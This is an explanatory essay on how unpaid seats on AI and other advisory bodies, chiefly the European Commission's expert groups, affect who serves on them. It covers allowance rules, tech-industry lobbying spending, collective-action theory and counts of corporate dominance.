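# Unpaid seats on AI advisory bodies and who fills them

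## What is an advisory seat, and who pays for the time it takes?

An advisory body is a panel, forum, committee or expert group that advises a public authority but cannot decide for it. Governments, the European Union and the United Nations have set up such bodies on artificial intelligence (AI), with members from companies, universities, charities, trade unions and other public authorities. Members often serve without pay. The work still takes days of their time, and who bears the cost could affect who applies for a seat, who gets one, and how much they can do with it.

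The European Commission, the EU's executive, for example, has detailed written rules on these questions. It calls its advisory bodies expert groups and lists them in a public register. In April 2015 it had 830 of them, with 25,000 members, according to a recommendation by the European Ombudsman, the official who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission's *Reply by the Commission on a request for information*, written for an Ombudsman inquiry that opened in July 2024, gives a lower figure of about 660 groups, plus 460 sub-groups.

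The headcount is less certain. The European Ombudsman's infographic *European Commission's Expert Groups* (2016) reports only about 6,000 experts in the system, but it also reports around 800 groups averaging 30 participants each, or about 24,000 in total. So the 25,000 is probably a count of seats, and the 6,000 may leave out national officials or count each person once.

### What an advisory body can and cannot do

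*Establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups*, a 2016 European Commission decision, governs the Commission's expert groups. Officials call its provisions "the horizontal rules" because they apply across all departments. The decision defines an expert group as an advisory body that the Commission or one of its departments sets up and expects to meet more than once. Groups can advise on proposals for new laws, on how existing laws work in practice, and on the detailed follow-up measures (delegated and implementing acts) that the Commission adopts once a law is in force.

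Some of these groups consist entirely of national officials, some of independent scientists, and some of interested parties such as companies and consumer organisations, while others mix these. Parliament and the Council, the EU's legislature, can also write advisory bodies into a law, as they did in the AI Act, which provides for an Advisory Forum of interested parties and a Scientific Panel of independent experts.

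An expert group can issue opinions, recommendations and reports, but unlike a regulator, it cannot license a product, fine a company or order a company to stop selling. In *Framework for Commission expert groups* (2016), the paper that accompanied the horizontal rules for these groups, the European Commission kept full independence over how it uses their advice. The rules exclude the committees of national representatives that supervise the Commission's implementing powers, which have their own regulation.

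Lobbying is harder to separate from advice. In a lobbying meeting, an outside party asks for an official's time and puts its case. A member of an expert group holds a standing place, usually won through a public call for applications, works through an agenda that the Commission sets, and owes professional secrecy. Many organisations do both, so interest representatives must sign up to the Transparency Register, the public list of those who try to influence EU policy, before they can take a seat. Registration is also usually required for meeting a commissioner, and since December 2014 commissioners and directors-general have published their meetings with outside organisations, as the news agency Agence Europe reported in *Ombudsman calls for more balanced and transparent expert groups*.

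An open consultation is a call for written views that anyone may answer. The Commission normally publishes a factual summary within eight weeks of the closing date and a fuller analysis later. It does not routinely give expert groups a written response like this, though it says it often tells them how it will use their advice.

### Why anyone wants a seat

The Commission can ignore its expert groups' advice, but a seat is still worth having because the groups often help prepare legislation. Van Ballaert (2015), in *The Politics behind the Consultation of Expert Groups*, found that expert groups had helped prepare 33.5% of a sample of Commission proposals from 2010 to 2013. Departments consulted a group significantly more often when a proposal cut across policy areas or relied heavily on setting standards. Whether the proposal was politically prominent made no significant difference. These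 findings measure how often groups were involved, not how much they changed the proposals.

Much of a seat's value comes from timing. Groups can work on a measure before a formal text exists, and on implementing acts before the draft goes to the committee of national representatives. *European Commission reforms Expert Groups* (2016), a statement by Greens/EFA, a political group in the European Parliament that has long campaigned on the subject, describes the advice as shaping "the very first drafts of EU laws". A member who spots a problem at that stage can raise it while officials can still change course.

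Members also see things that outsiders miss. The Commission is supposed to publish agendas and background papers before meetings, but most discussion happens behind closed doors. From December 2017 to the time of its reply, the Commission counted 178 meetings across the whole system that the public could attend or watch online. Departments may also withhold documents on legal grounds. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission applies the rules governing expert groups*, from February 2025, found that nothing obliged departments to disclose that they had done so, which means outsiders may not know to ask for a paper that members are reading.

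Members also get to know the officials who are writing the policy. A Commission official chairs the vast majority of groups, the responsible department usually acts as secretariat, and meetings normally take place on Commission premises.

The last advantage is a say in the wording of the advice. Members may vote, help formulate recommendations and act as rapporteur (the person who drafts a text for the group). If they lose a vote, they can have their reasons annexed to the group's report. Observers may speak if the chair lets them, but they cannot vote or help draft the advice. Even full members are not guaranteed a place at every meeting, because a department can decide whom to invite according to the topic, but those it leaves out can still vote.

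### Who sits there, and who employs them

The Commission sorts members into five types, A to E, and the type largely settles who pays the person in the room.

The Commission appoints Type A members in a personal capacity. They must act independently and in the public interest, and must file a declaration of interests, which the Commission publishes. Type B members are also individuals, but each represents an interest that several organisations share, such as that of consumers or small firms. They need not be independent, because the interest they represent is known. If an applicant for a Type A seat has a conflict of interest, the Commission can appoint that person as Type B instead.

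A Type C member is an organisation, such as a company, trade association, charity, trade union or university. It sends a delegate to represent it, and can replace that delegate or send different people for different agendas. Type D and E members are public bodies, which must send civil servants or other public employees.

| Type of member | Who attends | Who normally pays that person's salary | Can the Commission pay for their time? |
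|---|---|---|---|
| A: individual in a personal capacity | The individual | A university, institute or other employer; nobody, if self-employed or retired | In exceptional cases |
| B: individual for a common interest | The individual | Usually an organisation with that interest; nobody, if self-employed | No |
| C: organisation | A delegate of its choosing | The organisation | No |
| D: national, regional or local authority | A public employee | The authority, so taxpayers | No |
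| E: other public body | A public employee | The body itself | No |

The salary column describes the usual case, since the rules do not regulate wages. They do presuppose an employer, though. Unless a Type B member is a self-employed consultant, the organisation that employs them has to join the Transparency Register.

According to the Ombudsman's 2015 figures, national administrations made up 70% of the average group, organisations 22% and individual experts 8%. In a group of 30, that is about 21 officials, six or seven delegates from organisations and two or three individual experts. The state already pays the officials for their time, so the question of a fee arises mainly for the other nine or so members.

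### What the Commission pays

Advisory bodies in general use four arrangements: no payment, reimbursement of expenses, an allowance for each day of work, and a fee for a defined task. The Commission's system uses all four.

A member can easily receive no money. Under Article 20 of the horizontal rules, the Commission "may" reimburse travel and subsistence, within the department's budget. When a meeting is online, nobody travels, so members have nothing to claim, and they are not paid for the hours they spend reading beforehand.

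Members of advisory bodies are normally reimbursed for travel and subsistence but not paid for their time and work. Article 21 states the principle that participants "shall not be remunerated for the services they offer". The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 April 2026 establishing the Simplification Platform* (2026) is a recent example. It created a group to advise on cutting red tape, and up to 15 of the group's members are individuals representing business, trade unions and employers, and civil society. They get travel and subsistence costs but no fee. The full group normally meets twice a year, but the Commission also wants evidence-based input that its staff can use directly, and much of the preparation may take place in writing or by video.

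The allowances that experts receive for attending meetings cover living costs while they are away from home, although the term "daily allowance" can make them look like pay. A member who spends the money on meals and a hotel earns nothing from it. According to the European Commission's *Increase of expert allowances* (2023), a guidance note from its research department, experts travelling to meetings from January 2023 could receive EUR 113 a day, up from EUR 92, and EUR 168 for accommodation, up from EUR 100. The same decision governs these rates and reimbursement for expert groups.

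The Commission can pay members for their time through a "special allowance", but the conditions are strict. The group's work must be essential to developing or monitoring EU policy or legislation, or to adopting implementing measures. The advice must be so specific that the policy could not reach its objectives without it. Only Type A members and similarly independent invited experts can qualify, and they must have come through an open call. The department needs prior authorisation from the budget department and from the Secretariat-General, the Commission's central coordinating office. The 2016 rules set a maximum of EUR 450 for each full working day, rounded up to the nearest half day, and the paid days may include preparation.

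The special allowance is a day rate, although the Commission has to tie it to specific tasks. A pure task fee is paid for the product instead of the day. The Commission's Scientific Committees, which assess risks to health and the environment, have used both. At one stage, members received EUR 385 for each meeting day, and a rapporteur received a separate sum that varied with the workload. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1514* (2015), which dates from August 2015 despite its number, justifies supporting members beyond their expenses because the committees' work was essential to the EU's policy objectives.

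It is difficult to establish how often the Commission pays the special allowance. The rules do not require it to publish a yearly total. Departments must publish their reasons for paying, but separately for each group, in the founding decision, the call for applications or a financing document. The Commission must publish an individual's earnings only if they exceed EUR 15,000 for the task. At EUR 450 a day, that takes more than 33 days of work, which few advisers are likely to reach. The Commission also decided in 2016 that experts' pay should not appear with their published declarations of interests. The 2015 figures give a rough upper limit. Individual experts were 8% of participants, and some of those would have been Type B, so fewer than 8% would be eligible for the allowance under the present rules.

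### "Unpaid" usually means that someone else pays

Suppose a seat takes ten working days a year, including reading. At the Commission's maximum rate, that is EUR 4,500 of expert time. The register lists all four of the following members as unpaid, but they cover that time in different ways. A trade association's delegate does the work as part of the job, funded by member companies' subscriptions. A professor does it on a university salary. A charity's policy officer does it on donors' money and has to put off other work. Someone who runs a small firm or works freelance loses the income.

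Paying only Type A members makes some sense, because they are supposed to speak for nobody and so nobody else has an obvious reason to fund them, whereas a delegate has an organisation behind them. But that organisation may not be able to afford it. In a submission to the Ombudsman's 2014 consultation, members of the Financial Services User Group (FSUG), which represents consumers and other users, said that consumer organisations had too few staff to fill enough places on a payments expert group to balance it, and asked for "realistic remuneration".

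The European Parliament reached a similar view in *Control of the Register and composition of the Commission's expert groups* (2017), a resolution on the new rules. It recalled that the Commission had not always found enough experts to represent small firms, consumers, trade unions and other public-interest organisations, often because of the cost of taking leave or, for a small firm, finding a replacement. Parliament called these "alternative costs" and asked the Commission to look for ways to cover them. It also asked for an assessment of an allowance system to help under-represented groups acquire the expertise they need to participate fully.

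The idea had a precedent in one group, where the commissioner for enterprise policy could pay participants from small and medium-sized firms EUR 500 a day, for up to ten days a year, for preparation and time away from the business. But the European Ombudsman, who closed the inquiry into expert groups in November 2017 broadly satisfied with the reform, left funding for groups with few resources to politicians because the matter was partly political. The Simplification Platform, which the Commission set up in 2026 to hear from small businesses and non-governmental organisations, among others, only reimburses members' expenses.

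## Why would an unpaid seat favour some interests over others?

A seat takes roughly as many hours for a large company as for a small firm or a charity, but the large company is more likely to consider the time worthwhile. It has more people to spare, and a change of wording may be worth a great deal of money to it. It may also have information that officials need.

### What 20 days cost a small organisation

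A hypothetical seat that requires 20 working days a year, at €400 for each day of a policy specialist's time, would cost any organisation that holds it €8,000 a year. A non-governmental organisation (NGO) with five staff, each working 220 days a year, has 1,100 working days, so the seat would take up 1.8% of its staff time. A company with a policy team of 50 has 11,000 working days, so the seat would take up 0.18% of the team's time.

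A determined NGO could probably find 1.8% of its staff time for a seat. But if only one of its five people knows about AI, the seat takes 9% of that person's year, and seats on three such bodies would take 27%. The company can send whichever of its 50 people is free. If the NGO puts off a grant application to make time for the seat, it may lose income as well.

### What the technology industry spends in Brussels

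The most detailed figures on the size of companies' lobbying operations come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign for tighter limits on corporate lobbying. The groups use data from the EU's Transparency Register, where companies declare their own spending. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the groups put the technology industry's spending on lobbying the EU at about €151 million a year. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) gives a figure of €97 million for 2021, and notes that the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI had recently started lobbying in Brussels. The campaigners also counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying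 as EU considers easing digital rules*.

A newer figure covers only technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each in EU lobbying spending. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), written with Corporate Europe Observatory, found that the 23 in this group were spending a total of €73 million in May 2026, 58% more than in 2020. Kitson (2026) reported in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, citing a *Financial Times* analysis, that by October 2026 Amazon and Meta were each spending close to €10 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million.

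At €400 a day, €10 million would buy 25,000 days of work, or about 114 people for a year. Some of the money goes on consultants and offices, but the biggest spenders could still afford a team of 50.

The first example describes the gap between a few very large companies and everyone else, including most technology firms. The €151 million covered 733 registered groups, and the ten largest spenders accounted for €49 million of it, according to TechCentral.ie's *American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels* (2025). The other 723 averaged about €140,000 each. The 890 lobbyists average 1.2 per group across all 733, so a 20-day seat would take about 7.5% of an average group's lobbying time, close to the 9% for the NGO's lone AI specialist.

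These sums are harder to compare with the budgets of digital-rights groups, the NGOs that campaign on matters such as privacy and surveillance. Since September 2021, organisations that register as non-commercial have had to declare their whole budget and their main funders, and can no longer declare a separate lobbying budget. The whole budget can include rent, litigation and work unrelated to the EU. If a digital-rights group declares €1 million and spends a fifth of it on lobbying, Meta, with €10 million, appears to outspend it ten to one when the real ratio is fifty to one.

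The companies' declarations contain errors too. LobbyControl and its partner suspect that many companies declare too little, and they regard their own totals as underestimates. But when they complained to the register's staff in 2025 about entries that seemed too high or too low, the resulting corrections came to €47.7 million, of which only about €2.5 million were increases and the rest were reductions and deleted entries. The campaigners left 16 implausibly high entries out of the 2026 table, which should reduce overstatement, but the figures remain rough.

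### Why a few large firms organise more easily than millions of users

Some groups find it easier than others to decide to spend money on a shared goal. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) explained why. He considered benefits that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to win them, such as a favourable law. In a large group, one more contribution makes no noticeable difference, and each member will get the benefit anyway if others do the work. A rational, self-interested member therefore does nothing, even if the whole group agrees on the goal. Large groups organise only if someone compels the members to contribute, as a union does when membership is compulsory, or if contributors get something that others don't. Olson's examples of such rewards include the American Medical Association's scientific journals and the American Legion's social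 clubs.

In a small group, one member may gain enough to justify paying for the whole effort. Suppose a change to some guidelines would be worth €1 million to one company. The €8,000 seat pays for itself if it raises the chance of that change by just 0.8 percentage points. A different change worth €1 to each of ten million users would be worth ten times as much in total, but no single user would spend an afternoon on it.

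According to Olson, business has an advantage because it divides into industries, most of which contain only a few firms. Of 421 American trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. In almost half of all trade associations, a handful of members paid nearly 50% of the costs. The technology industry's spending in Brussels is similarly concentrated, with ten of 733 groups accounting for about a third of it.

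But Olson did not think that business wins on everything, because business as a whole is a large group and has the same difficulty organising as any other. About 5% of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for American industry, provided about half of its money, and it often failed to stop laws it opposed. On this reasoning, companies should have the greatest advantage on an advisory body with a narrow remit, such as the testing rules for one kind of product, and less on a forum about AI in general. The developers of the most advanced models may be an exception, since they are few enough to count as a small group on either kind of body.

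The theory explains charities much less well. Olson admitted that it was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, which speak for people other than their own supporters. He pointed out that no evidence could refute the theory if it counted every motive as self-interest, including a donor's wish to feel moral. Many digital-rights groups and safety-focused organisations rely on grants and donations, so they don't need millions of beneficiaries to pay subscriptions. Olson's theory can explain why users of AI systems have no mass organisation, but the number of NGOs working on their behalf depends more on what foundations choose to fund.

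The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had already described the result in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), complaining that the better-off, and business above all, were far more likely to belong to organised groups. In one count that Olson took from the book, 825 of 1,247 American lobbying organisations, or 66%, represented business.

Schattschneider also argued that the stronger side in a dispute prefers to settle it privately, while the weaker side gains by drawing in a wider public. An advisory body that meets behind closed doors seems to suit the stronger side. If so, an NGO might sensibly turn down a seat it could afford and spend its 20 days on a public campaign. This makes it hard to tell from an organisation's absence whether it was crowded out or chose a better use of its time.

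### What officials get in return

Olson's theory is about people who want something from government, while the political scientist Pieter Bouwen studied what government wants from them. In *Corporate lobbying in the European Union* (2002), he treated access as a trade in which officials give more access to those who can supply the information they need. He called this information "access goods" and identified three kinds: expert knowledge of a technology or market, information about what a whole sector wants across the EU, and information about what a whole sector wants within one country.

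The Commission drafts laws with a limited staff, and Bouwen argued that it therefore needs expert knowledge more than anything else. Large companies have that knowledge in-house. A trade association is slower because its members first have to agree on a position, but it can tell officials what the sector as a whole would accept. Van Ballaert found that Commission departments consult expert groups more often on proposals that rely heavily on setting standards. This fits Bouwen's account, because those proposals need the most technical detail.

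Bouwen compared companies with trade associations, so applying his argument to NGOs is an extrapolation. His argument doesn't put all NGOs at the same disadvantage. An AI developer knows how it trained its model and what a proposed test would cost to run. A safety-focused organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities has some of the same knowledge, and may be willing to report what a developer would rather leave out. A consumer group may know more than either about the complaints people make, but that knowledge will help less if the meeting is about test procedures. So the trade in information could favour safety-focused organisations with technical staff over other parts of civil society.

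Money seems to help organisations gain access, though it may help some types of group more than others. *Biased access?* (Rasmussen and Gross, 2014) found some evidence that lobbying budgets have both effects on who gets onto the Commission's advisory committees.

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff offered another explanation of why officials welcome help. They argued that lobbyists subsidise the work of legislators who already agree with them. A legislator cares about many issues but has limited time and staff, so free research, political intelligence and drafting from a lobbyist let the legislator do more on one of those issues without changing any opinion. This would explain why lobbyists in the US Congress spend much of their time with allies, which would be wasteful if their aim were to buy votes or change minds.

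Unpaid members of an advisory body can subsidise a department in much the same way. A company that lends a specialist to draft a chapter of a report saves officials weeks of work. An official who mainly wants to protect consumers needs such help just as much, but the groups that would like to provide it have less staff time to spare. The result could lean towards business even if no official changed their mind or favoured anyone. The analogy is imperfect because Hall and Deardorff's lobbyists choose whom to help, while members of an advisory body have to work with the department that appointed them.

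### Reasons to expect the opposite

Officials also care whether their advisory bodies look balanced. A department that takes advice only from companies can expect complaints from the European Parliament, the Ombudsman and the press, and a proposal that seems one-sided may be harder to pass. So if fifteen companies already have seats, one consumer group may be more useful to the department than a sixteenth company. Officials who think like this will look for NGOs, encourage them to apply and choose them more readily.

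This motive probably varies in strength with the political priorities of the day. LobbyControl counted 138 attendees at five workshops the Commission held while drafting the Digital Omnibus, its November 2025 proposal to loosen EU rules on data and AI. Of these, 114 were companies and nine were civil-society organisations. Some imbalance was to be expected, because workshops about the burden of regulation attract the firms that bear it. But NGOs' share of meetings with commissioners' personal staff also fell, from 22% under the first von der Leyen Commission to 16% under the second. Neither set of figures covers seats on expert groups, where officials may take more care.

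An NGO may also want the seat more than a company does. From the start of 2025 to September 2026, American companies on the register averaged 5.5 meetings each with the Commission, and EU companies 2.4, according to figures Kitson reported from the Dutch publication Emerce. A company that sees officials regularly already has some of the advantages of a seat, while a small NGO may have no other way to get them. A seat can also impress funders. An organisation that exists to influence policy might consider €8,000 a low price for one.

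By Olson's reasoning, companies also have a motive not to take part, because a firm whose trade association has a seat benefits from the association's work without spending time on it. In small groups, according to Olson, there is a "surprising tendency" for small members to exploit large ones in this way, and the group usually does less than would be best for it. NGOs can also pool their effort by letting a federation hold one seat for all its members. A single application can therefore represent one company or hundreds of organisations, so a simple count of applicants is misleading.

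### How equal treatment can produce an unequal body

Those arguments don't show whether companies actually apply more often than NGOs. If they do, an authority can treat every applicant alike and still end up with a body that business dominates. Suppose 100 firms and 100 NGOs could serve on an advisory body with 20 seats, and 30 firms and ten NGOs apply. The authority could choose half of each group, which gives 15 firms and five NGOs, or insist on ten of each.

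| Hypothetical body with 20 seats | Firms | NGOs |
|---|---|---|
| Could have applied | 100 | 100 |
| Applied | 30 | 10 |
| Seats if the authority takes half of each | 15 | 5 |
| Seats if it insists on equal numbers | 10 | 10 |
| Share of applicants it must then accept | 33% | 100% |

If 30 businesses and ten NGOs apply for 20 seats, accepting half of each group gives business 75% of the seats without any favouritism. To have equal numbers, the authority would have to accept every NGO, including any that lacked the right expertise or duplicated another. A ten-seat body would make this easier, because the authority would need only five of the ten NGOs.

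The arithmetic works the same way for any numbers. The ratio of business seats to NGO seats is the product of three other ratios:

business seats ÷ NGO seats = (ratio of populations) × (ratio of application rates) × (ratio of acceptance rates)

In the example, the ratio is 1 × 3 × 1 = 3, or three business seats for each NGO seat. To bring the ratio down to 1, the authority would have to accept NGOs at three times the rate of firms.

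Different causes can produce the same mix of members. If 20 firms and 20 NGOs had applied and the authority had chosen 15 firms and five NGOs, business would again have 75% of the seats, this time because of selection. Only a list of applicants would show whether the imbalance came from who applied or from whom the authority chose. This matters because paying members for their time might persuade more NGOs to apply, but it would do little about an authority that preferred companies.

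Assuming equal populations is also a simplification. The Transparency Register lists more than 8,250 companies and trade associations and fewer than 4,750 NGOs, according to LobbyControl. If both groups applied and succeeded at the same rates, companies and trade associations would hold at least 63% of the two groups' combined seats. If they were three times as likely to apply, with equal success rates, they would hold about 84%.

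A judgement about bias depends on the population benchmark, meaning the set of organisations that could have been chosen. Rasmussen and Gross used registered interest groups as their benchmark, and concluded that business dominated the committees without being generally favoured at selection. A register is a reasonable benchmark for selection, because the organisations on it have already shown an interest in EU policy. But it is a poor one for judging whether everyone affected has a voice, because it leaves out organisations that could not afford to follow EU policy and what Olson called the "forgotten groups", people who share an interest but have no organisation.

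## Does business dominate the Commission's expert groups, and is selection the cause?

Companies and their associations hold more seats on the Commission's expert groups than any other interest outside government. Campaigners have counted these seats several times, and they blame the imbalance on the officials who choose the members. The counts are fairly convincing evidence of who holds the seats, but they can't show whether officials preferred business or too few other organisations applied. Research that compares the members with the wider population of lobby groups suggests that officials are less to blame than campaigners claim.

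### The 52% figure

The European Parliament froze the budget for expert groups in November 2011 and again in March 2012 because its members thought big business dominated the groups. It released the money in September 2012, after the Commission broadly agreed to four conditions. Business would no longer dominate any group, lobbyists would no longer sit as independent experts, new groups would recruit through open calls, and the Commission would publish agendas, minutes and members' contributions.

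A year later, the Alliance for Lobbying Transparency and Ethics Regulation (ALTER-EU), a coalition of more than 200 civil society groups, checked what had changed. Its report *A Year of Broken Promises* (2013) covers the 38 groups and sub-groups with non-government members that the Commission created or renewed in the year to 20 September 2013. Big business held 52% of the non-government seats, while small firms and trade unions each held 3%.

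The corporate share of non-government seats varied widely between Commission departments. It was only 9% in the environment department's new group and 10% in the education department's, but more than 60% in three other departments. Adding up ALTER-EU's membership figures for each group gives the number of seats behind those three percentages.

| Department | New groups, counting sub-groups with their parent | Non-government seats | Corporate share |
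|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation and customs | 3 | 72 | 79% |
| Secretariat-General | 2 | 25 | 64% |
| Enterprise and industry | 4 | 189 | 62% |

One group on value added tax held 42 of the tax department's 72 seats, and 86% of that group's members were corporate. The Secretariat-General had only 25 seats, but its figure matters because that office was supposed to make the other departments keep the Commission's promises.

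The enterprise department's 189 seats probably include some double counting. The listing gives 80 seats to CARS 2020, a group on the future of the car industry, and its four sub-groups. The main group had 16 places, ten of them corporate. Five times 16 is 80, so ALTER-EU seems to have counted the same 16 members five times. Counting them once would leave the department's corporate share at 62%, because its other groups had a similar mix, but it would give the department less weight in the overall 52%.

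A simpler measure avoids this problem. If sub-groups are counted as part of their parent groups, the Commission created or renewed 32 groups, and corporate interests had a majority of the non-government seats in 17 of them, or about half.

### Who counts as business

ALTER-EU had to classify the members itself because the Commission's own labels were unreliable. BusinessEurope, the largest employers' lobby in Brussels, sat in 55 groups. The register of expert groups variously described it as an NGO, a trade union, an association and an international organisation, and only once as corporate. The trade magazine CIO reported that the Commission had labelled 17% of the corporate organisations in the new groups as corporate and 66% as "associations".

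ALTER-EU's category of corporate interests covers companies with more than 250 employees or a turnover above €50 million, associations made up mainly of such companies, the consultancies, law firms and accountants that represent them, and industrial farming. Small firms have a separate category, as do "hybrid" organisations, such as think tanks that depend on corporate money and research institutes that do contract work for companies.

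The business share depends on where these boundaries are drawn. Including small firms, companies held about 55% of the seats. Adding the hybrids, which had 8%, gives 63%, but this is an upper limit because some hybrids are partly public bodies. ALTER-EU classed COPA-COGECA, which represents European farmers and agricultural cooperatives, as corporate because it judged that agribusiness dominated the organisation's positions. Counting it as a farmers' organisation would give a lower figure.

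The 52% also includes people whom the Commission had appointed as independent experts. ALTER-EU judged that more than half of the new experts in this category represented big business, and that 93% did in the tax department. One of the experts appointed as independent was a lawyer at a corporate law firm who also chaired a privacy task force at the International Chamber of Commerce. An authority counting the advisers who depend on business for their income would probably want to include that lawyer, although a lawyer with business clients can arguably still give independent advice.

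The 52% is a share of the members who are not national officials, not of the whole group. An average group of 30 has only about nine such members, and 52% of nine is about five. Those five are the largest bloc outside government, but national officials outnumber them by about four to one.

### How officials can shape a group before anyone applies

Almost 60% of the new groups had no open call for applications, according to ALTER-EU. The research department created eight groups without one, and the health department created three. Without a call, NGOs could not apply and officials approached the members themselves, so any imbalance in those groups has little to do with how many organisations wanted a seat.

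The wording of an open call can also discourage some applicants. In April 2013 the Commission's home affairs department set up a group on data retention. An EU law required telecoms companies to keep records of their customers' calls and messages for between six months and two years, and privacy campaigners wanted to abolish it. The call asked for applicants with "a genuine commitment" to carrying out the law effectively, so a privacy group would have had to misrepresent its views to qualify. All seven non-government members represented the telecoms industry or had close links to it. A list of applicants might well have shown no privacy campaigners, which would have looked like a lack of interest.

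The Commission also rejected two NGOs, the Dutch SOMO and the German WEED, that applied to join an expert group on agricultural commodity markets. Both had worked on financial speculation in food. ALTER-EU classified 15 of the 16 non-government members the Commission appointed as corporate, and the other represented farmers. Two rejections from one group can't establish a pattern, and ALTER-EU, which described both NGOs as qualified, is an advocacy group. But the rejections show that a shortage of applicants was not the whole explanation.

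Departments also disagreed about what made a group balanced. The tax department defended one of its groups as balanced because eight members worked in consultancy and eight in multinational companies. The education department considered a group balanced if no single interest had a majority of the non-government seats. Two departments could therefore receive identical applications and appoint very different groups.

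Open calls did not guarantee a place for civil society either. The department responsible for digital policy used them for both of its new groups. According to CIO, the group on information technology research had 12 corporate members, 12 academics, two small businesses and one hybrid. Corporate interests had no majority, but the list includes no NGO or trade union. In the other group, made up of young advisers, only two of the 27 members were corporate.

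### Counts after the 2016 reform

The Commission adopted new rules in May 2016, and departments had until the end of that year to apply them. In February 2017 Corporate Europe Observatory, one of ALTER-EU's leading members, examined ten groups, some old and some new. It found that corporate interests held 70% of the seats assessed, NGOs 13% and trade unions 2.5%.

The rise from 52% to 70% does not show that the reform made things worse, because the campaigners picked the ten groups mainly for their political importance and said the sample was not representative. Three of the ten were research groups meant only for independent experts. Of the other seven, five had a corporate majority. The most lopsided was a working group on the car industry, in which 51 of 61 members directly represented companies. The corporate share of the Commission's platform on tax avoidance, however, fell from 60%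 in 2013 to below half.

In October 2017, the register listed 731 expert groups, and interest groups were members or observers in 223 of them (about 30%). Political scientists often sort interest groups by how concentrated their stake is. "Specific" interests, such as companies, trade associations and usually trade unions, have a clear role in production. "Diffuse" interests, such as consumer and environmental groups, represent a large and loosely connected public. Specific interests made up most of the interest-group members in most of the 223 groups, and many groups had few diffuse interests or none. These shares are not comparable with ALTER-EU's because trade unions count as specific interests here.

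Diffuse interests' share was on average 25 percentage points higher in groups working on farm subsidies and regional funding than in groups working on regulation. The difference remained after allowing for how many NGOs and business organisations had registered an interest in each subject. A likely reason is that the public can easily see who gains from a subsidy, so the Commission has more to fear from the interests it leaves out. If that is right, NGOs will probably be less well represented on AI bodies, which mostly advise on regulation.

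The same comparison offers little support for the idea, suggested by Bouwen's account of access as a trade in information, that business gets its seats because it has technical knowledge. Groups that included independent scientists, a rough sign of a technical subject, did not have a significantly lower share of diffuse interests. The sign is rough because scientists may supply the knowledge that companies would otherwise have supplied.

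Diffuse interests also had a smaller share in the groups of the Commission's older departments than in those of its newer ones. Older departments may still follow habits formed when business was almost the only organised interest in Brussels. This would be a form of selection, even if no official consciously preferred companies. How much the public cared about a subject made only a slight difference.

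### Testing whether officials favour business

Rasmussen and Gross used the interest groups on the EU's register as their benchmark and linked them to a dataset of the members of the Commission's advisory committees. They could then compare registered groups that had seats with those that did not, and examine which characteristics made a seat more likely.

Their findings that business dominated the committees and that it was not generally privileged in selection can both be true if business groups are more numerous, or if they have more of whatever helps any group to get in. Access also varied considerably between policy areas, so some departments may have favoured business despite the general finding, possibly including the tax department.

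Groups organised at EU level, such as European federations, had the clear advantage, and it was largest on permanent committees. This fits Bouwen's account, since a federation can tell officials what its members across the EU think. A national consumer or digital-rights group is at a disadvantage, but so is a single company. An NGO in an established field can join a federation, but a new field may not have one.

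There is evidence that lobbying budgets help some types of group more than others, so an NGO with a company's budget might not get a company's access. Budgets also mean that business can be "not generally privileged" and still hold most of the seats. Suppose the register lists 100 business groups and 100 NGOs, and 80 of the business groups have large budgets but only 20 of the NGOs do. If 30% of the groups with large budgets get a seat, and 10% of those with small ones, business ends up with 26 seats and NGOs with 14. Anyone comparing groups with similar budgets would correctly find that being a business made no difference, even though business had 65% of the seats. Officials would not be favouring companies as such, but NGOs would still be losing seats because they have less money.

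Neither dataset records who applied, so equal chances of a seat could also result from two opposite effects that cancel out. NGOs might apply half as often as companies because of the cost of a seat, and officials might accept them twice as readily to make the groups look balanced.

### What the register leaves out

The same group can look fair or badly skewed depending on the benchmark. In this invented example, firms and NGOs on the register have an equal chance of a seat.

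| Hypothetical policy | Firms | NGOs |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations affected | 200 | 1,000 |
| Organisations on the register | 150 | 100 |
| Seats | 15 | 10 |
| Seats as a share of registered organisations | 10% | 10% |
| Seats as a share of affected organisations | 7.5% | 1% |

The authority has been even-handed when its choices are compared with the register. Among everyone affected, however, a firm is seven and a half times as likely as an NGO to have a seat, and the whole difference arose before anyone applied.

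Registration was voluntary when Rasmussen and Gross did their work, which makes their benchmark somewhat less certain. The 2016 rules then made registration a condition of membership for organisations. This made members easier to identify, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that 97% of the relevant members in its sample had registered. But it also made the register a worse measure of who might have wanted a seat, because organisations that never tried to join a group are less likely to appear in it. The Commission reported a noticeable increase in registrations in the nine months after the new rules, so some organisations probably registered because they wanted to apply.

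Even so, the register helps to check the campaigners' claims. In the ten groups examined in 2017, corporate interests had more than five seats for each NGO seat. By LobbyControl's figures, the register now lists fewer than two companies and trade associations for each NGO. If the mix was similar in 2017, the larger number of registered business organisations explains only part of the imbalance, and each held, on average, about three times as many seats in those groups as a registered NGO. The estimate is crude, since the groups were hand-picked and one organisation can hold several seats. But if the true figure is close to three, something about applications, budgets or selection put NGOs at a disadvantage in the most contested groups, even if the system as a whole did not favour business.

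No published benchmark covers everyone an AI rule might affect, so the best available substitute is to compare several and see whether they agree. The register already leans towards organisations with money, so a group that looks skewed even compared with the register has a serious problem. A group can look fair by that comparison and still have one.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

ALTER-EU had complained to the European Ombudsman about the groups in 2010. The Ombudsman closed that case in December 2013, finding that the Commission had appropriate rules for ensuring balance. But Emily O'Reilly, the Ombudsman at the time, promised to keep watching, and in May 2014 she opened her own inquiry, OI/6/2014, with a public consultation.

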